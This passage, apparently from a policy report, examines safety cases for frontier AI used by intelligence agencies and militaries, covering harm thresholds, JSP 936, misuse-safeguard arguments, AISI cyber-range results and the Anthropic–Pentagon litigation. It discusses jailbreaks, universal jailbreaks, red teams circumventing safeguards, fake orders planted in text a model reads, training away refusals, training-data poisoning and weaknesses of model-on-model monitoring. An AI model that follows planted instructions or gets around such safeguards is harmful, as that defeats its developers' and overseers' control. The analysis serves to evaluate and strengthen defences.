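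The multiplication is valid only if the subsystems fail independently, and Weaver warns that independence gets harder to achieve as designs get more complex. Suppose that in one of every ten cases where the first subsystem fails, the same fire also defeats the second. The combined chance is then one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. A reviewer who sees two small probabilities multiplied together in a safety case should ask what could cause both failures at once.

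### Three ways to draw the line for an AI model

In the example of the break-in at the foreign ministry, the safety case clearly has to cover attack code that spreads to a hospital, and the theft of the model. The author has three options for the ministry's own losses:

- **Exclude authorised harm.** The ministry's losses do not count, as with a shell and its target.
- **Count all harm.** The ministry's losses count like anyone else's.
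- **Exclude authorised harm conditionally.** The ministry's losses drop out only if a separate legal and political review has approved this kind of operation. Otherwise they count.

A hypothetical example shows the problem with counting authorised harm towards a risk threshold. Suppose the threshold is £10 million a year, and an agency's current model adds an expected £50 million of damage to targets and £4 million to third parties each year. A better model would add £80 million to targets but only £1 million to third parties, because it makes fewer mistakes. Both models fail if all harm counts, and the more careful one looks worse. Excluding authorised harm means that both pass and the more careful one looks better, which is surely the right order.

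Someone who wants to count all harm could argue that the case should also count the harm an operation prevents, which is how governments justify such operations. But the author would then have to estimate whether the stolen documents will help avert a war, and an optimistic enough estimate could justify almost anything. A developer without access to the intelligence couldn't make that estimate.

A safety case that excludes authorised harm covers only questions its author can answer with evidence. But a minister might then read that the better model carries £1 million of expected harm, well under the threshold, and never learn about the £80 million of authorised harm. This omission matters more for an agency's language model than for a shell, because everybody already knows what a shell does.

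The agency also decides who is a target. If an agency copied the Russian-aligned hackers' attacks on hotel Wi-Fi and declared every guest to be of intelligence interest, it would improve its safety case without protecting anyone, because the guests would no longer be third parties and their losses would no longer count.

Conditional exclusion limits both problems. It is also the closest of the three to nuclear practice, which forbids every launch until the president orders it. If the approval is missing, has expired or covers a different kind of target, the intended harm counts toward the total again and the case will probably fail.

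Britain already has something like this for military AI. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, requires project teams to identify everyone an AI system affects, explicitly including "targets of military action". The ethical assessment therefore covers enemy soldiers, who are missing from the munitions list. Teams must assess the effects on each group and justify the negative ones. JSP 936 distinguishes "harmful effects" from "intended military effects", but even for intended effects, teams must show that the benefit of using AI outweighs any wider damage.

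Each use of AI also gets an ethical risk rating, which determines who has to approve it. Minor and moderate risks can be approved within one branch of defence. Critical ones go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, by exception, to ministers. The rating reflects the risk that remains after precautions, so a team that overestimates how well its precautions work could end up with a more junior approver.

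This probably does not count as a separate review, since the ministry approves its own projects. Outsiders have also had little chance to check how it rates them. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page from an AI ethics tool created with the ministry's research laboratory, the toolkit for assessing ethical risk was not available to the public.

Another danger is that the officials who approve an operation may assume that the safety case has dealt with the harm, while the author of the safety case assumes that the officials have. Nobody then weighs, say, the chance that the foreign power retaliates. The simplest remedy is to list the excluded harm on the first page of the safety case, with an estimate of its size, the name of whoever approved it and the date when the approval lapses. With that addition, conditional exclusion looks like the best of the three options, provided that the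 reviewers don't work for the unit that will run the model. An agency that can't find independent reviewers should have to count all the harm.

### What AI companies count, and whether they have lowered the bar

Google DeepMind's definition of misuse comes closest to simply excluding intended harm, because a harm does not count as misuse if the developer consents to it. This makes the definition weaker than either of the weapons systems above, where the authority to do harm comes from the state.

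Anthropic's position is less clear. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) discusses an earlier idea of an "affirmative case" that models won't autonomously try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. That claim would not cover a catastrophe that a government ordered. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. Anthropic (2026) describes the third version of the policy as a voluntary framework "to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems". That description could include a catastrophe that a government wanted, but it would not obviously include the break-in at the ministry, which is far too small to be one. The company's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons affects governments more directly, but it rules out kinds of use regardless of how much harm they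 cause.

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, object more broadly that AI companies and AI safety organisations use the language of safety engineering while setting their own limits on risk. In established safety engineering, they argue, society first decides how much risk to accept, and a safety case then shows that a system stays within that limit. They say these organisations cite an arms race with China as justification, and that the result is lower safety standards for military AI. One of their examples is Google DeepMind's safety framework at the time, which derived a "robustness target" from a safety case, when in their view the target should have come first.

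They contrast this with safety integrity levels, a scale engineers use for protective systems. At the strictest level, a system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The AI frameworks they examined contained promises to avoid a "large-scale catastrophe" but no definition of one and no probability.

They are right that the numbers are missing, and the illustrative thresholds in the first section do not fill the gap. Their claim that companies have *lowered* military thresholds is harder to establish, because it requires comparing what armed forces accepted before with what they accept now. On paper, the British forces have kept their standards. Where AI replaces an existing method, JSP 936 requires the project team to consider the performance targets that the old method had to meet. However, the Ministry of Defence also calls the policy an "aiming point" and lets teams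 tailor the requirements when an AI system can't comply, which a company in a hurry could exploit.

They also overstate the public's role in setting American safety thresholds, which they say came largely from broad democratic deliberation. That may be true of power stations, but officials and engineers set the limits for nuclear weapons. Weaver recounts that an early Defense Department study simply assumed the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters, and recommended a maximum of one in 125 per year for atomic bombs. The far stricter one-in-a-million limit for warheads came from a 1968 letter by Carl Walske, a Pentagon official.

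A developer could also reply that its own field has already accepted part of the criticism. Buhl and colleagues put the objectives before the argument, as Khlaaf and West want. That does not settle who should choose the objectives when the customer is an army.

Khlaaf and West are not entirely consistent about harm to the target. They write that safety includes preventing hazards "due to the system intent itself", which sounds like an argument for counting all harm, including harm to the target. But they also say military testing is meant to prevent casualties while "maximizing the destruction of intended adversaries" within the laws of war. This second position is close to that of the munitions rules.

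### A warhead has one function

The nuclear limits are workable because they stop applying at a clear moment, when the enabling signals arrive. Any nuclear explosion before then is a failure. An AI model has no such moment, because an agency may give it thousands of instructions a day, and an authorised instruction can lead to steps that nobody authorised. If officials approve the theft of a diplomat's email and the model breaks into a hotel's Wi-Fi provider to get it, it is unclear whether their approval covers the break-in. The exclusion therefore has to apply to particular tasks and targets, since a blanket approval for "the model" would cover translation, target selection and attack code.

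The engineering methods behind weapons safety cases also transfer poorly to AI. With ordinary software, an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges in JSP 936 that this is often not possible with machine learning. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a notice from Britain's regulator of military flying, warns that the resulting risks may be hard to quantify in a safety case. It also says that testing in all foreseeable conditions is infeasible, as it already is for complex conventional software.

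A stronglink works because almost nothing else resembles the signal that opens it. But a language model takes its instructions as ordinary text, so an enemy can plant a fake order in a document the model will read. If a second copy of the model checks the first, the chance that both fail isn't simply the product of their failure rates, because whatever fools one copy will often fool the other.

The Military Aviation Authority recommends designs that make the AI less critical. For early uses in aircraft, it advises freezing the model after training and using it only within defined conditions. Monitors built with traditional techniques can limit what the whole system does. The Authority also suggests manual overrides and "kill" switches for some drones.

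For the agency's hacking model, such a monitor could be a simple program that blocks all traffic to addresses outside an approved list. Suppose the model picks a wrong server in one of every 200 operations, and the program fails to block one in every 1,000 forbidden addresses. If the failures are independent, an attack reaches a wrong server once in 200,000 operations. Engineers can test the program thoroughly because it has only one job. But if an analyst has put the hospital's address on the approved list by mistake, the program lets the attack through every time.

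## Testing the usual arguments against misuse

Developers usually argue that misuse of a powerful model will not do serious harm, either because the model is too weak to help much or because its safeguards keep it from helping the wrong people. Researchers published a detailed example of the weakness argument in 2024 and of the safeguards argument in 2025, focusing mostly on attackers with little money and training. Neither argument works when a government agency runs the model with the developer's consent, but much of the safeguards argument still applies to foreign spies who use a commercial service.

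### The inability argument in 2024

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model adds no unacceptable cyber risk, even with all its safeguards removed. Developers largely relied on some version of this argument at the time, often without spelling it out. The template gets from the claim to the test results in four steps:

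1. The developer claims that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues put no number on "unacceptable", because they think nobody can yet calculate these risks reliably.
2. Experts list the ways the harm could happen. Each one combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as an engineer with no security training who looks for software flaws at a power company.
3. The developer chooses stand-in tasks. For finding and exploiting flaws, these are exercises in which the solver has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. The developer also finds out how well people at different skill levels do on them without help.
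4. Testers push the model as hard as the attacker would, and show that its help does not bring the engineer up to the level of someone with a few years of security experience.

This covers attacks that resemble known ones. For new kinds of attack, the developer monitors how people use the model after release and takes the model offline in an emergency. The developer could do neither on an agency's classified network.

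Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the easiest attacks first, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern for other attacks. This shortcut makes sense if only the model's skill matters, but it is much weaker when the attacker already has most of the skills.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares an attacker's resources to a ladder, with rungs such as expertise, money, infrastructure and access. Attackers start with different rungs already in place, so a model that adds a few may leave a beginner far from the top but be enough for a state to reach it. For example, a model that was only good at sorting stolen email would be useless to someone who had none, but it could help an intelligence agency, which may have terabytes of it that nobody has had time to read.

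### What a state adds to the model

The 2024 template sorts attackers into seven tiers, from a disgruntled worker with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. It gives an untrained engineer up to $1,000 and several weeks. The state spends $10 million to $1 billion on a single operation, at least ten thousand times as much, and can take years.

A state can also make the model more capable than the version the developer tested. It can fine-tune the model on secret data, such as a private collection of unpublished software flaws. Its programmers can build tools that let the model run other software, keep notes and divide up work. Experts can watch the model and correct its mistakes.

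Goemans and colleagues list the secret data as a defeater. They propose setting a conservative threshold, so that a model counts as too dangerous well before it reaches the worrying level. This would work if the developer knew roughly how much a state could improve the model, but an agency is unlikely to tell it.

The definition of uplift in Goemans and colleagues' template causes a separate problem. A model uplifts an attacker if it raises them to the level of a higher tier. A well-resourced state is already in the top tier, so no model could uplift it, and every model would pass. Goemans and colleagues partly anticipate this by calling for a better framework that also counts larger and more frequent attacks. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without the model, which would avoid the problem altogether.

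The inability argument also doesn't suit consented use, because the agency wants the model for its dangerous capability. If the developer could prove that the model can't break into networks, the agency would look for a different model. The developer can still argue inability for harms that nobody wants, such as a hacking model helping someone design a biological weapon. But its tests would have to account for the possibility that the agency might fine-tune the model.

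### Finding people and guiding weapons

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, which tests how well models can find people and write software for weapons. The paper points out that much of what protects people from intelligence agencies is cost. The data that would identify them is often online or for sale, but analysts are expensive and need a lot of time to go through it.

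One test used social media posts from two fictional protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata. In 200 tasks, models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and who was worth investigating. The median task contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model at both jobs, took about 11 minutes to produce a full assessment. The posts were repetitive and sounded artificial, so the scores are better for comparing models than for predicting how well the models would do on real people's posts.

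Other tests used real data. In one, models had to guess where each of 6,000 Flickr photos was taken, using only the image. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km, and it placed almost a quarter of the photos within 1 km. The best players of GeoGuessr, a game about guessing locations from street-level images, have a median error of 151 km. The players saw different images, but they had the advantage of being able to look around the scene.

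Another test had models estimate where 1,697 Twitter users lived from a week of posts written in 2010. The best models had a median error of about 20 km. For 135 users, at least one of the six models came within 1 km of home. Most of these users had mentioned a place such as a street, dormitory or venue, but 17 were located from subtler clues such as slang, sports teams and transit lines. Anthropic attributes the other 23 close guesses mostly to luck. An agency with phone records or intercepted messages would have far more information than a week of old tweets provides.

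For the weapons tests, models wrote flight software for a simulated four-rotor drone, saw how it flew, and revised the code. They had 12 to 15 flights per trial. Claude Opus 5 did best overall:

| Task | Easier setting | Harder setting |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the drone into a vehicle | Hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches | Hit a vehicle that blended into its surroundings on 8% |
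| Drop a payload within 5 metres of a target | Landed almost every drop on a stationary target | Succeeded on 28% of flights against a weaving target in gusty wind |
| Fly to a destination with unreliable GPS | Usually stopped within a metre or two when GPS worked | Came within 5 metres on about a third of flights when GPS dropped out |

No model could reliably hit vehicles that were camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys, and none succeeded under the worst GPS interference. These failures give a developer only limited support for an inability argument, because the steering test required each model to track the vehicle with its own code and a low-resolution camera. Some real drones have a separate tracking module, which would remove the main cause of failure in the harder settings, and a state that builds drones could add one.

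The models also worked without the internet or an engineer to help them, and Anthropic calls the results "a floor rather than a ceiling". That seems right for what a state could get out of the models, but less so for how the software would perform in a real drone, because the simulated scenery was much simpler than the real world and nobody flew the code on actual hardware. Anthropic also did not measure uplift, so the results don't show how much a state with its own weapons engineers would gain.

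### A hardened network with no planted way in

The evidence against inability arguments is strongest in hacking. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Decoder reports that the attack has 32 steps and that AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI then built harder networks, and in December its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest one in every run they completed.

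Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the company's corporate, management and research systems are separate, and that its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches for attacks on individual machines. Unlike in earlier tests, AISI did not plant a way in. Each model started without login details on a computer that could reach the network. It was told only to take control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools.

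*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In the 2024 template, a state is expected to spend at least $10 million on one operation, enough for almost 60,000 runs at the median price.

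Twelve successes in a row show only that the failure rate is below about one in four, with 95% confidence, by the rule used for nuclear components in the previous section. Even a failure rate of one in four would matter little to an agency that can make thousands of attempts, although each failed attempt on a real network risks alerting the target.

Several features made the network easier to attack than it should have been. No human or AI defenders responded to attacks, and AISI had turned off a Windows protection for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network had no cloud services, which is unusual today, so the results may not apply to most real organisations.

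Two of AISI's other caveats apply differently when a state is the operator. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do, but an agency with a helpful-only model would have no such safeguards either. AISI also noted that better tools, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results, and a state can supply all three.

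OpenAI had already stopped relying on the inability argument. Its highest cyber rating, "Critical", applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. In August, before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at launch in November, and AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support that rating for both models.

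A narrower inability argument may still be possible. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The model averaged a 100% success rate on network attack exercises but only 52% on exercises in evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Poor evasion would reassure someone worried about criminals, but it could weaken an agency's safety case because the target would be more likely to notice the operation.

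### How the safeguards argument measures effort

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, start from a model that is already capable of helping with serious harm. They imagine a developer that offers the model as an online service with refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and account bans. The developer then has to show that these make the harm so laborious that most would-be attackers give up. It does this by measuring effort:

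1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask.
2. A red team, meaning people whom the developer pays to get around the safeguards, tries to get useful answers. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unrestricted model's.
3. The developer plots how many requests each member of the team got answered against the time they spent.
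4. A separate team works out how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer adds this time whenever it would have banned someone on the main team.
5. The developer combines the results into an estimate of how long an attacker would need for any given number of answers.

The estimate is useful only if the red team tries hard to defeat the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues want its members to earn more for succeeding and to own no shares in the developer, because a shareholder might prefer the safeguards to hold.

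The developer also needs a time-cost curve, which gives the chance that an attack succeeds after a certain amount of work. Experts draw one curve for a world without the model and another for the unrestricted model. The developer then uses the red team's results to adjust the second curve for the model with safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 60 requests and would send two a day, which takes 30 days with the unrestricted model. If getting around the safeguards adds 90 days, the attacker needs 120 days to reach the same chance of success, and many attackers would give up before then.

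The red team keeps working after release, because new ways around the safeguards will appear. If the risk seems likely to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if someone published a universal jailbreak, a simple trick that makes the model answer everything. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month was enough time to respond.

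### From effort to expected damage

To get from hours to harm, the safety case uses a formula for uplift:

*U* = *R*(post) − *R*(none)

*R*(post) is the expected damage per year with the safeguarded model available, and *R*(none) is the expected damage without it. Each is calculated as:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after an attacker spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers keep going. The integral is the average chance of success. If half the attackers quit after a month with no chance of success and the other half work for six months and reach 2%, the average is 1%.

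The printed formula for *R*(none) seems to contain a mistake. It uses the success curve for the unrestricted model when it should use the curve for a world without AI, which Clymer and colleagues define a few lines earlier. They describe the calculation correctly elsewhere. Because safeguards can only slow an attacker down, the uplift under the printed formula could never be above zero, and every model would pass.

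To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose there are ten attempts a year, each of which would cause $2 billion of damage if it succeeded. Beginners have an average chance of success of 1% without AI, 1.5% with the safeguarded model and 10% with the unrestricted one. A state succeeds 30% of the time without the model and 50% with the unrestricted version.

| Attacker and model | Expected damage without the model | Expected damage with it | Uplift |
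|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners, safeguards on | $0.2 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Beginners, safeguards off | $0.2 billion | $2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| State, safeguards off | $6 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion |

With beginners, the safeguards prevent $1.7 billion of expected damage a year, so the argument for them is strong. (The misprinted formula would give an uplift of minus $1.7 billion here.)

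A state that can already do these things without AI may still gain more from the model than beginners do. With these numbers, the unrestricted model raises the state's chance of success by 20 percentage points and the beginners' by only nine. The objection that giving the state the model changes little has some force in relative terms, because the model multiplies the beginners' chance by ten and the state's by less than two. But in percentage points, the state's uplift would be smaller than that of the beginners without safeguards only if the model raised the state's chance of success to less than 39%.

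The formula also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, which is doubtful for a state because a cheap and fast model lets the same staff run more operations. If the state went from ten attempts a year to 30, the expected damage with the model would be $30 billion and the uplift $24 billion. Only $4 billion of that uplift would come from a better chance of success in the original ten attempts. Testing only how often the model succeeds would miss the other $20 billion, which comes from the extra attempts.

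Under the approach to intended harm from the previous section, damage to an operation's targets isn't counted if an independent review has approved the operation. If 5% of the damage falls on third parties, the state's uplift in the table shrinks from $4 billion to $0.2 billion, which is still twice that of the beginners with safeguards on. Whoever writes the safety case would need evidence for the 5% figure, which the red team's results would not provide.

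### The premises a state breaks

One of the main claims Clymer and colleagues make is that the model adds risk only by helping novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An intelligence agency is not a novice, and several other parts of their argument depend on the attackers being novices. For example, they assume that the members of the red team are more skilled on average than the attackers and have at least the same resources. A developer can hire people who are better at jailbreaks than a lone amateur, but it would struggle to hire a team more capable than a national intelligence agency.

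The argument also depends on the safeguards staying in place. Clymer and colleagues support this with their judgement that "no actor outside of the developer" is likely to be motivated and able to remove them. A government may well be both. It can require their removal in a contract or pressure a developer that refuses. Once it has its own copy of the model, it may also be able to train away the model's refusals.

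Once the safeguards are off, nobody needs to spend time getting around them, so the deployed model has the same success curve as the unrestricted one and the red team's measurements are irrelevant. In the example, a reviewer would have to use the safeguards-off figures from the first day. The month allowed for repairs doesn't help either, because the developer can't patch or withdraw a model that runs on someone else's network.

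The uplift formula comes with further assumptions that suit a lone attacker better than an agency:

- **Attempts are independent.** An agency shares what it learns, so a flaw that the model finds in one operation can be useful in many others.
- **Success takes at least two weeks of work.** GPT-6.2 Astra usually broke into Zero Energy in less than a day.
- **Extra requests each day don't help.** An agency can run hundreds of copies of the model at once.

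Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but say that developers can choose cautious versions of all of them. That is plausible for beginners, but for a state, caution might mean assuming that attempts multiply, every lesson spreads and the safeguards add no delay. Little of the original argument would then remain.

A rival state would have a strong reason to sabotage a model that an enemy's intelligence agency relies on, and could do so by planting harmful behaviour through the training data. Clymer and colleagues dismiss this danger in their safety case because nobody able to do it would want to help novices make pathogens. A safety case for the agency would need evidence about where the training data came from, including the data the agency added itself.

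### What still works against foreign abusers

When a foreign state abuses a commercial service, the developer still controls the safeguards, so it still makes sense to measure the effort needed to get past them. But the developer has to replace the estimates based on novices. The biggest change is in how long attackers persist. Three extra months of work might put off 19 out of 20 amateurs, while a salaried hacking unit would carry on. Against such a unit, safeguards work less by discouraging attackers than by slowing them down and making them easier to detect.

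In recent cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, since a request that fails once will often fail again in another wording. Even so, a refusal rate alone is a poor measure of protection against a patient attacker, which is a good reason to measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards instead, as Clymer and colleagues do.

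Each failed attempt also gives the developer another chance to notice the attacker. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk and monitors more of their activity. Wider monitoring can help against hackers who split an attack into harmless-looking tasks, as the Chinese group did with Claude in 2025. Anthropic caught that group only after some break-ins had succeeded. With supporting data, a developer could reasonably claim in a safety case for a commercial service that it will detect most long campaigns, but not that it will stop every break-in.

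The hypothetical developer in the 2025 safety case updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. If the median break-in takes about 15 hours, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy, an attacker could finish one before the next update. Clymer and colleagues leave harms that happen this quickly as an open question. Their method better fits a spying campaign lasting months, during which the hackers would have to keep finding new jailbreaks and accounts.

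Identity checks and bans are also weaker against spies than against amateurs. Clymer and colleagues expect experts to adjust a red team's results for illegal methods that the team can't try. The adjustment would be large for an agency that can produce convincing false identity documents. Hackers may not need their own accounts. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed the falling cost of attacks largely on ready-made hacking software combined with either cheap open models or commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. If a developer bans a reseller's account, the customers can move to another reseller.

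Foreign abusers can also switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. The Decoder reports that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did as well on 70 cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to five months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in 2025. Today's gap is wider on simulated networks, and AISI cautions that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in ability.

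Better open models make a commercial model's safety case look stronger, because they raise the expected damage without it. In the example with beginners, suppose open models raise the chance of success without the commercial model from 1% to 1.4%, while the chance with it stays at 1.5%. The commercial model's uplift falls from $100 million to $20 million a year, even though its safeguards have not improved and the expected damage with it available is still $300 million.

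## Limits set by contract, law and authority

Once an agency has a model with its safeguards turned off, the safety case may have to rest on promises about how the agency will use it, which could be a contract clause, a law that binds the agency, or a rule about who must approve an operation. Anthropic and the Pentagon spent much of 2026 in court over two such clauses, and the judges' findings are the best public account of what a developer can see and do after a military has its model.

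### What Anthropic had already allowed

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work, in March 2025. The terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These terms make it more likely that Anthropic had consented to the work in Iran, because the ban on facilitating violence comes from the company's general policy.

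The two uses that remained off limits were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a person deciding.

Neither restriction covers most operations against foreign powers. The agency in the opening example could break into the foreign ministry without violating either one. It could also read the messages of millions of people in another country, since they are not Americans, or have the model draw up a target list for officers to approve. Whoever wins in court, the two clauses therefore give very little support to a safety case for foreign operations.

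Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov's monitor recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitor could not block anything.

### From a negotiation to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (now renamed the Department of War), told officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

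Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it still refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too risky to use and the second that the Pentagon cannot do without it.

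Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors from doing any business with the company. He made the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That same day Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed him that "we are very close here".

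Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. The narrower one, Section 3252, defines such a risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August the California court ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. It also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising its views on AI, and it set the designation aside.

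The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September. The majority held that a person can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", in a list that includes "sabotage", means something deceptive, and that Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly.

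*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. Officials were already poised to move all classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's database of court cases still listed it as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic had defeated one designation and was still subject to the other.

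### Should a vendor have a say?

The government's main argument is that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, while nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues the point more calmly on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court. He writes that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure whether a critical tool will work.

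As an example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. If they did propose this, it was a bad idea, because an officer under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone.

Amodei replied that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended one of the two restrictions by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the other by arguing that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

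The first is an ordinary safety limit, like the top speed an aircraft manufacturer sets. The manufacturer knows how its product fails, and an air force that ignores the limit does so at its own risk. The second is a view about what the law should be, and the argument about elected officials is stronger there. But "any lawful use" came from a memo by an appointed secretary, and members of Congress are also elected.

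Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could buy a different model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. So the principle that officials make military decisions doesn't by itself justify punishing a company that declines to sell on their terms. A limit that both sides agree to in advance is also quite different from a right to approve each operation.

The D.C. Circuit's decision creates a problem for anyone who wants to use a model's training as safety evidence. The court counted the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as support for the Pentagon's finding of risk, and noted that they had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The California court describes only one incident, and it was mild. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency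 to fix the problem. Still, a developer that writes "the model will refuse this task" in a safety case may now be giving the Pentagon a reason to exclude it. That makes a helpful-only model commercially safer to sell, and makes the contract even more important as a limit on use.

### What "all lawful use" rules out

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and later published part of the text. Under the contract, the Pentagon may use the model for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording in March against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the model only in the cloud, keep control of its safeguards and involve staff with security clearances. Elon Musk's company xAI had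 reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days before OpenAI's deal.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, but outsiders cannot check the safeguards. If they work as OpenAI describes, they could be more effective than Anthropic's stricter clause. A developer that runs the model itself can notice a breach and cut off access, whereas Anthropic had no way of knowing whether anyone was following its clause.

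The obvious weakness of OpenAI's weapons clause is that it depends on policy the Pentagon itself writes. If the department stopped requiring human control in some situation, the clause as worded would no longer apply there. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when the parties signed it. That is the right way to draft such a clause, but to enforce it a developer would still have to discover a breach and be willing to sue its largest customer.

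The words "all lawful use" have the same problem in a more general form. They rule out what the law forbids, and the government has several ways of affecting what that is:

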